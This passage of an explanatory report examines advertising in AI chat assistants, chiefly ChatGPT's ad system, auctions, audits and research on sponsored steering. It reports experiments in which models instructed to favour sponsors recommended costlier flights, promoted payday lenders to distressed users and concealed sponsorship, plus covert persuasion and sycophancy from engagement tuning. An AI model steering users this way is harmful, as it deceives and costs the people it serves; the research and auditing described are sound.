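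Perplexity, an AI search company with no such business to build on, began testing advertisements in late 2024. It later withdrew them because it feared they would make people doubt its answers. In May 2026 it still showed products that people could buy, but advertisers couldn't pay to have theirs included.

### OpenAI's change of mind

In May 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that he called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. On December 2, 2025, he stopped all work on advertising with an internal "code red", PPC Land reported. About six weeks later, on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the United States.

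The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. PPC Land gave the opening price as $60 per thousand views, with a minimum commitment of $200,000, enough for about 3.3 million views. That minimum limited the test to large advertisers. Within six weeks OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers and an annualised run rate above $100 million, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so OpenAI hadn't yet earned that much.

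In May, OpenAI opened a self-service system to smaller American businesses and let advertisers pay by the click, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It expanded to 31 European countries in late August, and on August 31 it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the run rate had reached $1 billion.

This growth was fast but well short of OpenAI's plans. In April, the company expected to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. If revenue had not exceeded the August rate in any earlier month, OpenAI could have earned at most about $0.6 billion by the end of August. To meet its forecast, it would have needed to earn the other $1.9 billion in the last four months of the year, at an average rate nearly six times August's.

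In October, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries and said it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. The expansion brought the total to 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), which attributes the figure to OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, probably by mistake, since it also gives the September total as 63.

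OpenAI's competitors have taken different positions. Qiu and Mei compared companies' official statements as of May 2026:

| Product | Advertising |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, chosen using the whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or sometimes inside the summary |
| Google Gemini app | None documented |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but chats may inform advertising elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
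| xAI's Grok | None documented |
| Perplexity | Product listings, without paid placement |
| Anthropic's Claude | None, by public commitment |

Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026), and Search Engine Land (2026) reported in the spring that the company wasn't ruling them out. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers wouldn't influence Claude's answers, and that Claude wouldn't slip in other companies' products unasked. The promise also helps Anthropic market Claude as an alternative to ChatGPT.

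An assistant can earn advertising money without displaying ads. For example, someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots may later see ads for boots on Instagram. Meta therefore has a reason to want people to tell its assistant what they like.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the January announcement by Fidji Simo, then its chief executive of applications.

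| Principle | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible |
| Answer independence | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you"; they are separate and clearly labelled |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers can't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising; there will always be a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan |
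| Long-term value | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT"; user trust and experience come before revenue |

Anyone with a free account can check whether the ads are labeled, and a subscriber can check whether the ads are gone. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether the answers are independent of the ads or whether user trust takes priority over revenue.

The promise about time spent is also narrower than it may sound. OpenAI still tracks return visits, and each visit is another chance to show an advertisement. The company could keep its promise and still earn more by making ChatGPT a habit, particularly for people who are shopping.

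### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Suppose someone on the Free plan asks ChatGPT to plan a cheap weekend away with two children, and mentions that they own a tent. The advertising system first checks whether it may show this person ads. OpenAI excludes paid plans above Go, as well as users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. Free plan users can also opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

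OpenAI described its system in October, and EconoTimes summarised the next steps from that account. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists, so a conversation about tents should get a list close to that of an advertisement for campsites, even if the two share few words. Comparing the conversation with every advertisement would take too long, so the system uses an index that finds close matches quickly but can miss some.

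Advertisers can influence this search with "context hints", which describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI explains in *Ads in ChatGPT*, its guide for advertisers, that the hints don't work like the exact keywords advertisers can buy on search engines. The system also considers the advertisement's wording and the web page it leads to. If the user allows personalisation, the system can draw on their wider use of ChatGPT.

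A language model trained for the task then interprets the chat and picks candidate advertisements. It could infer, for example, that a family with a tent and little money has less use for a hotel. Further checks remove advertisements that break OpenAI's rules, don't fit the advertiser's targeting, duplicate another candidate or come from a campaign that has run out of money. Other steps estimate how relevant each advertisement is and how likely people are to engage with it.

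The language model doesn't pick the winner. That is the job of an auction, which OpenAI describes as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction,

Score = bid × relevance

Price paid = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Suppose a campsite bids $3 per click and has a relevance of 0.8, while a hotel chain bids $5 and has a relevance of 0.5. The campsite scores 2.4 and the hotel scores 2.5, so the hotel wins and pays $4.80 for a click. If the campsite raised its bid to $3.50, it would score 2.8, win, and pay about $3.13. Weighting by relevance lets the more relevant advertiser win with a lower bid, but a rival can still win by bidding enough.

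OpenAI recommends that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $3 a click, 2% of the people who see an advertisement would have to click on it to match the 6 cents a view that OpenAI charged at launch. Because a company that bills by the click earns nothing when nobody clicks, it has a strong reason to predict who will click, which isn't the same as predicting whom the product would help.

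After the auction, the system can still drop an advertisement that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, the advertisement appears below ChatGPT's reply with the advertiser's name, logo, image and text. A different language model writes a neutral sentence to introduce it. Similarly, Microsoft's Copilot uses an "ad voice" to explain how the advertisement relates to the conversation.

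OpenAI keeps the advertising models and code separate from the system that writes the reply, so a slow auction doesn't delay the answer. The advertising system receives information from the conversation, but OpenAI says the advertising doesn't shape the answer. This design supports the principle of answer independence but doesn't prove that it holds, because OpenAI controls both systems.

### What advertisers find out

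Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement, how many clicked and what it cost, but not the conversations. To learn how many people went on to buy something, they can put a small piece of OpenAI's code, called a pixel, on their website or send OpenAI sales records directly. OpenAI uses this information about what people do after leaving ChatGPT to choose later advertisements.

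An advertiser may still learn something about a person who clicks, because it writes the context hints for each group of advertisements and can add a tracking code to the link in each one. If a furniture shop made a separate group for people moving out after a breakup, it could infer from the code that a visitor might be one of them. The hints are loose, so the shop could be wrong.

Advertisers can also use their own data to target ChatGPT users. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media bought advertisements in ChatGPT to see how the system worked. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports 404 Media's finding that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers can't see who matched,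 and that a list must match at least 25,000 users before advertisers can target it. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked whether it scrambles raw addresses on upload, as Meta does.

Advertisers give these lists to OpenAI, so none of this amounts to selling users' data to advertisers. But a person who once gave a shop their email address may see its advertisement in ChatGPT as a result, which may surprise them if they have never mentioned the shop there.

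### How the rules have changed

OpenAI said from the start that its advertising would change over time. It has since loosened some rules but kept several of its original commitments. Advertisements are still labeled and separate from the answer, and the more expensive plans still have none.

In January and February, OpenAI said that advertisements couldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August 12 the company was allowing some health and finance advertisements, and that it had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI says its safeguards are still meant to keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations, so a permitted health advertisement still shouldn't appear under a question about a diagnosis. The two rules are in tension if a system selects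 advertisements by relevance, because an advertisement for a health product best fits a conversation about health.

OpenAI has also changed its description of how it selects advertisements. When the test began in February, OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. By May, according to Qiu and Mei, its documentation described an auction based "primarily" on relevance. In the current guide, OpenAI says that the system selects advertisements "based on expected relevance and outcomes". An auction may show the family with the tent an advertisement for the hotel, whereas the February rule would have shown them the campsite first.

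"Outcomes" presumably include clicks and purchases, since advertisers can now ask OpenAI to optimize for either. By the end of August, campaigns charged by the click or optimized for a result made up the majority. A purchase can be good evidence that an advertisement was useful, as when somebody finds the right tent. It can also mean that the system found someone who is easily persuaded, and the sale looks the same either way.

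The February test covered logged-in adults, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who hadn't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. This makes it harder to exclude children, because OpenAI relies on account information to estimate users' ages.

Personalisation now varies by country. The original test used people's past chats as well as the current one to target ads. Rijo (2026) reports in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* that OpenAI left personalised targeting off when advertising reached the European Economic Area in August. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, likewise describes a system that used the current conversation but not past chats or memories. Americans who leave personalisation on see more closely targeted ads.

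OpenAI has also begun to place advertising outside the box under the answer. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. In October, OpenAI introduced larger advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (Osmundson, 2026) describes this as a test in the United States.

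The image advertisements appear while the user waits and probably have little to do with anyone's decisions. Sponsored Agents are a bigger change. Users choose to click on them and should know that a business is behind the conversation, but they may trust the agent as they trust ChatGPT. A hotel's chatbot, for example, can ask them how much they are willing to spend.

### How often do people see advertisements?

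Several outside groups have counted the advertisements in chat assistants. LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026) summarised a test by the magazine WIRED, in which questions about travel brought up the most advertisements. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, Deda's study for SE Ranking and the Adthena count that Rijo reported all come from companies that sell marketing tools. The last row of the table comes from academic researchers.

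| Count | Date in 2026 | What they asked | How often an advertisement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED, via LLMBase | March | 500 questions in new chats | About 20% |
| Evertune | May 21 to June 8 | More than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories | 1 in 8 |
| SE Ranking, via Deda | Published in August | 50,006 commercial prompts | 1 in 4 |
| Adthena, via Rijo | Published in August | Queries in the United States | 4.47% |
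| Lurie and colleagues | Published in August | 335 prompts, in more than 127,000 conversations | About 3 per 100 conversations |

The rates seem to differ mainly because the questions differed. SE Ranking asked only about things people might buy, and found advertisements most often. In Adthena's data, retail accounted for 24% of queries but 39% of advertisements. Most people's use of ChatGPT is less commercial than SE Ranking's prompts, so one answer in four is probably far too high an estimate for an ordinary user.

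Some advertisements are irrelevant even in the conversations where advertisers most want to appear. SE Ranking judged that one advertisement in seven was for the wrong topic. One reason may be a shortage of advertisers, at least for some kinds of conversation. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had enlisted two advertising technology companies to fill unused advertising space.

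### Who sees them?

In an academic study, Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The accounts received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss the study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

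Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. Over a difference of $30,000, this compounds to 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the richer account would have little more than half the odds of the poorer one. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle that question.

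It is unclear why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had slightly different conversations. The result doesn't show that OpenAI set out to advertise to poorer people. Price has a separate and more obvious effect, because people with more money can buy a plan without advertisements. Among real users, both effects would lead to poorer people seeing more advertisements.

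The team found that the advertisements were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. Most promoted a company rather than a particular product, and about 57% came from retail and information companies. Independent evidence of this kind is scarce. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Ads for Agents*, that they knew of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot.

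### Paid results from outside tools

Pouryousef and colleagues studied how advertising can also reach users through the outside tools that assistants call. Assistants increasingly use such tools, for instance to search a shop's catalogue, and many do so through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The company running a tool can put paid items in the results it returns. The assistant's own model then processes those results and determines what appears in the reply to the user.

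The researchers contacted more than 100,000 openly accessible servers that offer such tools. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%, and 226 returned advertisements in response to test queries. The practice is therefore rare, although the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login.

Chat assistants disclose advertising poorly. Of the 6,499 advertisements the researchers collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit label such as "sponsored". In 42.2% of cases, they found neither a label nor any of the other disclosures they looked for: the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship behind it and some separation from unpaid results. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Tools often returned different paid links when a query showed an intention to buy, but didn't disclose them any better.

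A label may not help the user, because it reaches the model as text and the model may leave it out. OpenAI's rule that advertisements go below the answer doesn't solve this, since the paid item arrives as part of the material for the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid item carry a standard tag, which the chat app would display whatever the model wrote. The proposal relies on the companies that run these tools to tag their own advertisements honestly, and those companies had inserted more than half of the advertisements in the study.

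### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI's main justification for advertising is that it lets more people use good AI. The Free and Go plans require expensive infrastructure, and OpenAI says advertisements help pay for it, so that people get "fewer usage limits" or don't have to pay at all. For somebody who can't afford $8 a month, a better free assistant with an advertisement under some of its answers is probably a good deal, provided the advertising doesn't affect the answers.

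So far, however, advertising has paid for little. A run rate of $1 billion, divided among the more than one billion weekly users OpenAI reported in August, comes to less than a dollar per person per year, and was only about 2.5% of the company's total revenue at the time. Revenue per user varied widely, since ChatGPT had no advertisements in many countries, but subscribers, business customers and investors must still have been paying most of the cost of free use.

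ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it had advertisements, so the sensible version of OpenAI's argument is that advertising makes free access more generous or keeps it from shrinking. The best test would be whether free users get higher limits and better models as advertising revenue grows. OpenAI offers fewer messages to people who opt out of advertisements, which makes the exchange of advertising for access unusually clear. But it could create that difference either by raising the limit for people who see advertisements or by lowering it for people who opt out.

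Advertisers may not keep paying current prices. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a click from ChatGPT would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as a click from Google. One advertiser was paying $1.72. If that price were typical, shops would be spending nearly twice as much on each visit as it brought in, but it may not be. OpenAI has cited an online retailer whose sales were three times its ad spending, though companies naturally publicise their successes.

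If the lower figures are more accurate, OpenAI can charge advertisers less, show more advertisements or make each one more effective. Charging less would weaken the case that advertising can pay for free access. Showing more would annoy users, though they could at least see it happening. Making advertisements more effective could mean matching them more carefully to what people need, but it could also mean using more personal information or giving advertisers a larger part in the conversation.

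## Does advertising change what an assistant tells people?

Advertisers would influence a conversation most through sponsored steering, where a model favours a product in its own words because someone paid for it. If a family is planning a cheap camping weekend, for example, a campsite that pays for a box under the assistant's answer is simply advertising to them. It would be sponsored steering if the assistant itself recommended the campsite because of a payment.

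A company could make a model favour sponsors by telling it to, most easily in the system prompt. It could also train the model on data that favours them, such as records of which answers led to bookings with businesses that pay to advertise, and then there would be no instruction to find. Advertising might also change answers without favouring any sponsor, if it led a company to tune the model to keep users chatting after they had what they needed. In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the model to promote something.

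### Telling a model to favour sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families. Each model played a booking assistant on a travel site that earned commission from a few airlines. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise those airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting. They picked the sponsors at random each time, so a model's tendency to favour a particular airline can't explain the results.

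Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Models recommended the sponsored flight more often when details in the request suggested that the user was well off, at an average of 64% of the time compared with 49% for poorer users. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for well-off users was 74%. The paper gives its rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and zero in another, but only zero fits the model's overall average of 37%. Letting models reason before they answered widened the gap, raising the rate for well-off users by 17.5 percentage points and lowering it for poorer users by 9, though the decrease could be due to chance.

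Wu and colleagues also told the models how much money the user had and what commission the site would earn, then fitted an equation to the recommendations:

P(recommends sponsored flight) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × price gap / user's wealth + c × commission in dollars))

Here a is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, b is the weight it gives to the cost to the user, and c is the weight it gives to the site's income. A price gap of $750 is 15% of a user's wealth if they have $5,000, but less than 0.4% if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the cost to the user but much less consistently to the commission, so they were evidently not maximizing the site's income. They tended to recommend the sponsor, as suggested, unless the user seemed unable to afford it. Even when users had only enough money for the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the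 time on average.

In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials. Grok 4.1 Fast always did, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models brought up the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, although it was among the models least willing to recommend the more expensive flight.

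The most worrying test involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested suggested a lender in at least 60% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 1% or fewer.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, and that a traveller may have good reasons to pay more for a better airline. The post is right that none of this is evidence about what live assistants do. The point about better airlines is weaker, because the researchers assigned the sponsorships at random. Following instructions also doesn't explain the loan results, because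 a model that took its instruction literally would have mentioned a lender only if the loan would help. Claude Opus 4.5's results show that the wording allowed models to refuse.

Instructions to favor the customer weren't reliable either. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A travel site that put a similar instruction in its system prompt would need to test its effect.

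### Asking for the cheapest flight

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten open models and on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average (range 17% to 81%), and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. In a further test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points, although a user with $500 couldn't have afforded the sponsored ticket.

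The reproduction supports the general finding but casts doubt on the exact numbers. Both teams used GPT-4o to classify replies, and it classified 47% of the open models' replies in the reproduction as recommending the sponsored flight. When Maier and colleagues had two other models classify the same replies, the figure was 65% with one and 71% with the other. Estimates of how often the models concealed a sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34% of these replies.

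GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 of their trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, which avoids having to choose a judge but counted any reply containing a phrase such as "payday loan", including a warning against one. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and estimated that the overcount was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that. The result would still be alarming even if one reply in ten were a warning.

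They also tried adding a short request to the user's message:

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

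Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight. The paper's title attributes the benefit to the table, but the most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Among the open models, asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked nearly as well. Nobody tested the table alone, so the benefit may have come largely from telling the model exactly what the user wanted.

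This defence was also tested on an easy case, because the model had only two flights to list and was given both. A shopping assistant that searches a large catalogue could leave the best option out of its table. Somebody desperate enough to ask a chatbot for money advice also may not think to ask it to compare lenders.

### Steering people towards a product

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people act on recommendations. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. The researchers randomly marked one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

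| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

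People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so putting sponsored books first did little. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people did change their choices, and it was about equally effective with all five models.

The models wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also attached warnings to the alternatives or described them flatly, and conversations where a model did more of this were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. Praise for the sponsored book predicted little, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that anyone looking for sponsored steering should read what the assistant wrote about the unsponsored products.

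The warning and labels together reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. The labels identified the sponsored books but left the persuasive descriptions in place. Only 22% of people talking to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, though most of those who did could name the right book. The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Even with labels the score was only 35%, but some people may not have thought of clearly labelled promotion as bias.

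Some of the results are reassuring. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people persuaded by a chatbot valued their books about as much as anyone else. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

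However, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A chatbot that steers someone from one decent novel to another does little harm, but one that steers them to a flight at twice the price may cost them hundreds of dollars. *The Illusion of Choice* tested decisions that had a right answer, and people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points when researchers planted misleading sources and told a model to reframe the evidence. That was a deliberate attack in an artificial setting, but it shows how much people can lose when an assistant favours a bad option.

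### Advertisements woven into an answer

An assistant could also answer the question properly but mention a product in its reply. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*, describes a chatbot that did this using OpenAI's models. The chatbot inferred each user's interests from their chats and mentioned a matching product in its replies. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

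People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, people found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, though about half still didn't notice any advertisements. Many people saw that the chatbot had named a product but didn't think of it as advertising. When the researchers told them it was, they called the practice manipulative and deceptive. A company that judged this design by user ratings would therefore choose to hide the advertising, and its users would object only if they found out.

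*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied only the advertisement's position, keeping the advertisement and the answer the same. It converted 18,576 human judgments on 258 conversations into scores for four positions. The scores add up to one, so 0.25 would mean no preference for or against a position. People disliked advertisements before the answer. They preferred unlabelled advertisements late in the answer (0.35) to those after it (0.28), but preferred labelled advertisements after the answer (0.36) to those late in it (0.25).

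Participants also said they would be most likely to click on an advertisement if it came after the answer, whether or not it was labelled. The position readers like best for labelled advertisements may therefore also suit advertisers best, and OpenAI puts them there. But the experiment asked people what they would click on rather than measuring actual clicks, and it had no version without advertising for comparison.

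In all these experiments, the researchers instructed a model to promote something, planted misleading material or put an advertisement into the answer themselves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't designed to do any of this and that it optimises answers for "what's most helpful to you". The experiments show what an assistant could do if the company running it chose to, and that few people would notice, but they don't show that ChatGPT does it.

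Pouryousef and colleagues found paid results in some outside tools. An advertiser could still influence an assistant's answer through those results, without the assistant's maker intending it.

### Training a model to favour sponsors

There is much less evidence about training. Wu and colleagues used only prompts, and they acknowledge that a company could use other methods, such as changing the reward model. In probably the closest experiment, El and Zou trained models to win simulated sales, but those models were openly writing pitches for a seller. Nobody seems to have trained a general assistant to favour paying companies and then measured the quality of its advice.

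Models can pick up commercially convenient preferences without a sponsor. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that various models repeatedly rank artificial intelligence as the best option when people ask for advice in different fields. This shows that a slant can exist without an instruction in the prompt, but it isn't evidence that any company wanted it, since the slant might reflect enthusiasm for AI in the models' training text.

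A company's name can also affect how a model scores its advertisements. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) put different retailers' names on matched advertisements and had a model trained for the task score their relevance. The average score ranged from 55.8% to 60.7%, depending on the retailer, and some comparisons favoured prominent companies. In a relevance-weighted auction like OpenAI's, this bias would affect which advertisement appears under an answer, but not the answer itself.

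Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, by asking them to write programs that needed an AI service. Claude Code chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. When told that the rival's service was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's 88% of the time.

This preference seems to come at least partly from the product rather than from training. When the researchers ran the same Claude model outside Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's service only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's was better. Claude Code comes with a system prompt and a list of skills, one of which covers Anthropic's service. The model's written reasoning cited that skill as a reason to choose the service, although the skill's description only covered when to use it and included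 no instruction to prefer Anthropic. No advertiser was involved, and a company's coding tool might reasonably default to its own service. Still, the result suggests that investigations of sponsored steering need to test the model both inside and outside the product.

### Tuning a model for more use

Advertising could also change answers by making people's use of the assistant more valuable to the company. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay by dfewer published by the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer with more money than the users, and that the developer eventually stops optimising the tool for users and instead shapes them to suit advertisers. The essay gives no evidence that this has happened.

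Meta's experiment showed that training on users' reactions changes what a model writes. It is much less clear that advertising makes companies do more of this training. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update came nine months before the company announced that it would test advertisements, so the pursuit of growth was enough by itself to produce it. No outsider can tell whether OpenAI's models would be different if the company sold no advertising.

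This kind of influence wouldn't break the promise of answer independence as most people would understand it. An assistant could treat advertisers and non-advertisers alike and still be too agreeable, or prolong a simple task, because the company wanted more visits. Paying for a plan without advertisements wouldn't help if subscribers got the same model.

### What audits of live answers have found

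Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ChatGPT's live answers with and without advertising. Communicate Online described an audit that used simulated accounts and found that advertisements were displayed separately from the answers, but the advertising could still have influenced what the answers said.

SE Ranking's study has the most relevant figures. According to Deda, the answer's sources did not include the advertiser in more than 96% of cases. Search Engine Land reported that the answer mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time and cited the exact page in the advertisement 0.09% of the time. Both rates would be far higher if ChatGPT routinely recommended whichever company had bought the space below its answer.

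But the study can't rule out subtler steering, because it doesn't report how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands if they hadn't advertised. If the usual figure were 3%, 4.44% would be a substantial increase. Some of the advertisements were off-topic, and a good answer would rarely mention those companies anyway. Comparisons between products have the same problem. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT cited 3.63% of advertisers in its answers, compared with 11.53% for Google's AI Mode. Google might be favouring its advertisers, or it might have more relevant ones.

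### How to test answer independence

A proper test would compare answers from accounts that differ only in whether they show advertisements. ChatGPT's free plan makes part of this possible, because users can opt out of advertisements. Researchers could set up identical free accounts, opt out half of them at random, and ask both groups the same questions on the same days. This would be better than comparing free accounts with paid ones, which may use different models.

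This comparison would detect an instruction that the company gives only when advertisements are on. It would miss a slant in the model itself, since both groups would get it. To look for that, researchers would need to see whether answers change after a company starts paying:

Effect = change in mentions of new advertisers − change in mentions of similar companies that don't advertise

Suppose ChatGPT mentions a group of hotels in 4% of relevant answers before they advertise and 6% afterwards, while similar hotels go from 4% to 5.5%. The estimated effect of advertising is the difference between the two increases, or half a percentage point. But the hotels might have started advertising because they had just opened a popular new branch, which would raise their mentions anyway. Researchers could deal with this by recruiting small businesses and paying for advertisements for a random half of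 them. They would have to keep checking the answers for months, because a slant from training might appear only when OpenAI updates the model.

The chatbots that Salvi and colleagues studied steered people partly by adding warnings about other books and describing them briefly, so besides counting mentions, researchers should record the order of the options, the length of each description, the caveats, the prices and any obvious alternative that is missing. People who don't know which companies advertise should do at least some of the grading, because Ai and colleagues found that even the most consistent AI judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when two answers swapped places.

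The test would also have to be large. If ChatGPT normally mentions a brand in 4.4% of answers, researchers would need about 500 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. To detect a rise of one percentage point, they would need about 7,300 per group, and more if they asked the same questions repeatedly. The audit with simulated accounts covered more than 127,000 conversations, so a test this large is feasible. Before trusting a finding of no effect, researchers should check that their method can detect the bias in a model they have secretly told to favour certain brands.

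Even a very good outside test can only show that any effect is smaller than a certain size. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't check for subtle changes without access to OpenAI's training data or methods. An independent auditor with that access could read the system prompts, trace what information reaches the model that writes the answers, and see whether clicks or purchases count as rewards in training.

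To find out whether advertising leads OpenAI to tune its models to increase use, the auditor would also need to know how the company chooses between versions. When two versions are equally helpful, for example, it might choose the one that brings people back more often because it expects more advertising revenue. The company could also give a random group of users a model chosen without any data on use or revenue, keep them on it for six months, and compare how well their problems were resolved with how well other users' were.

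## What pulls companies back towards their users' interests?

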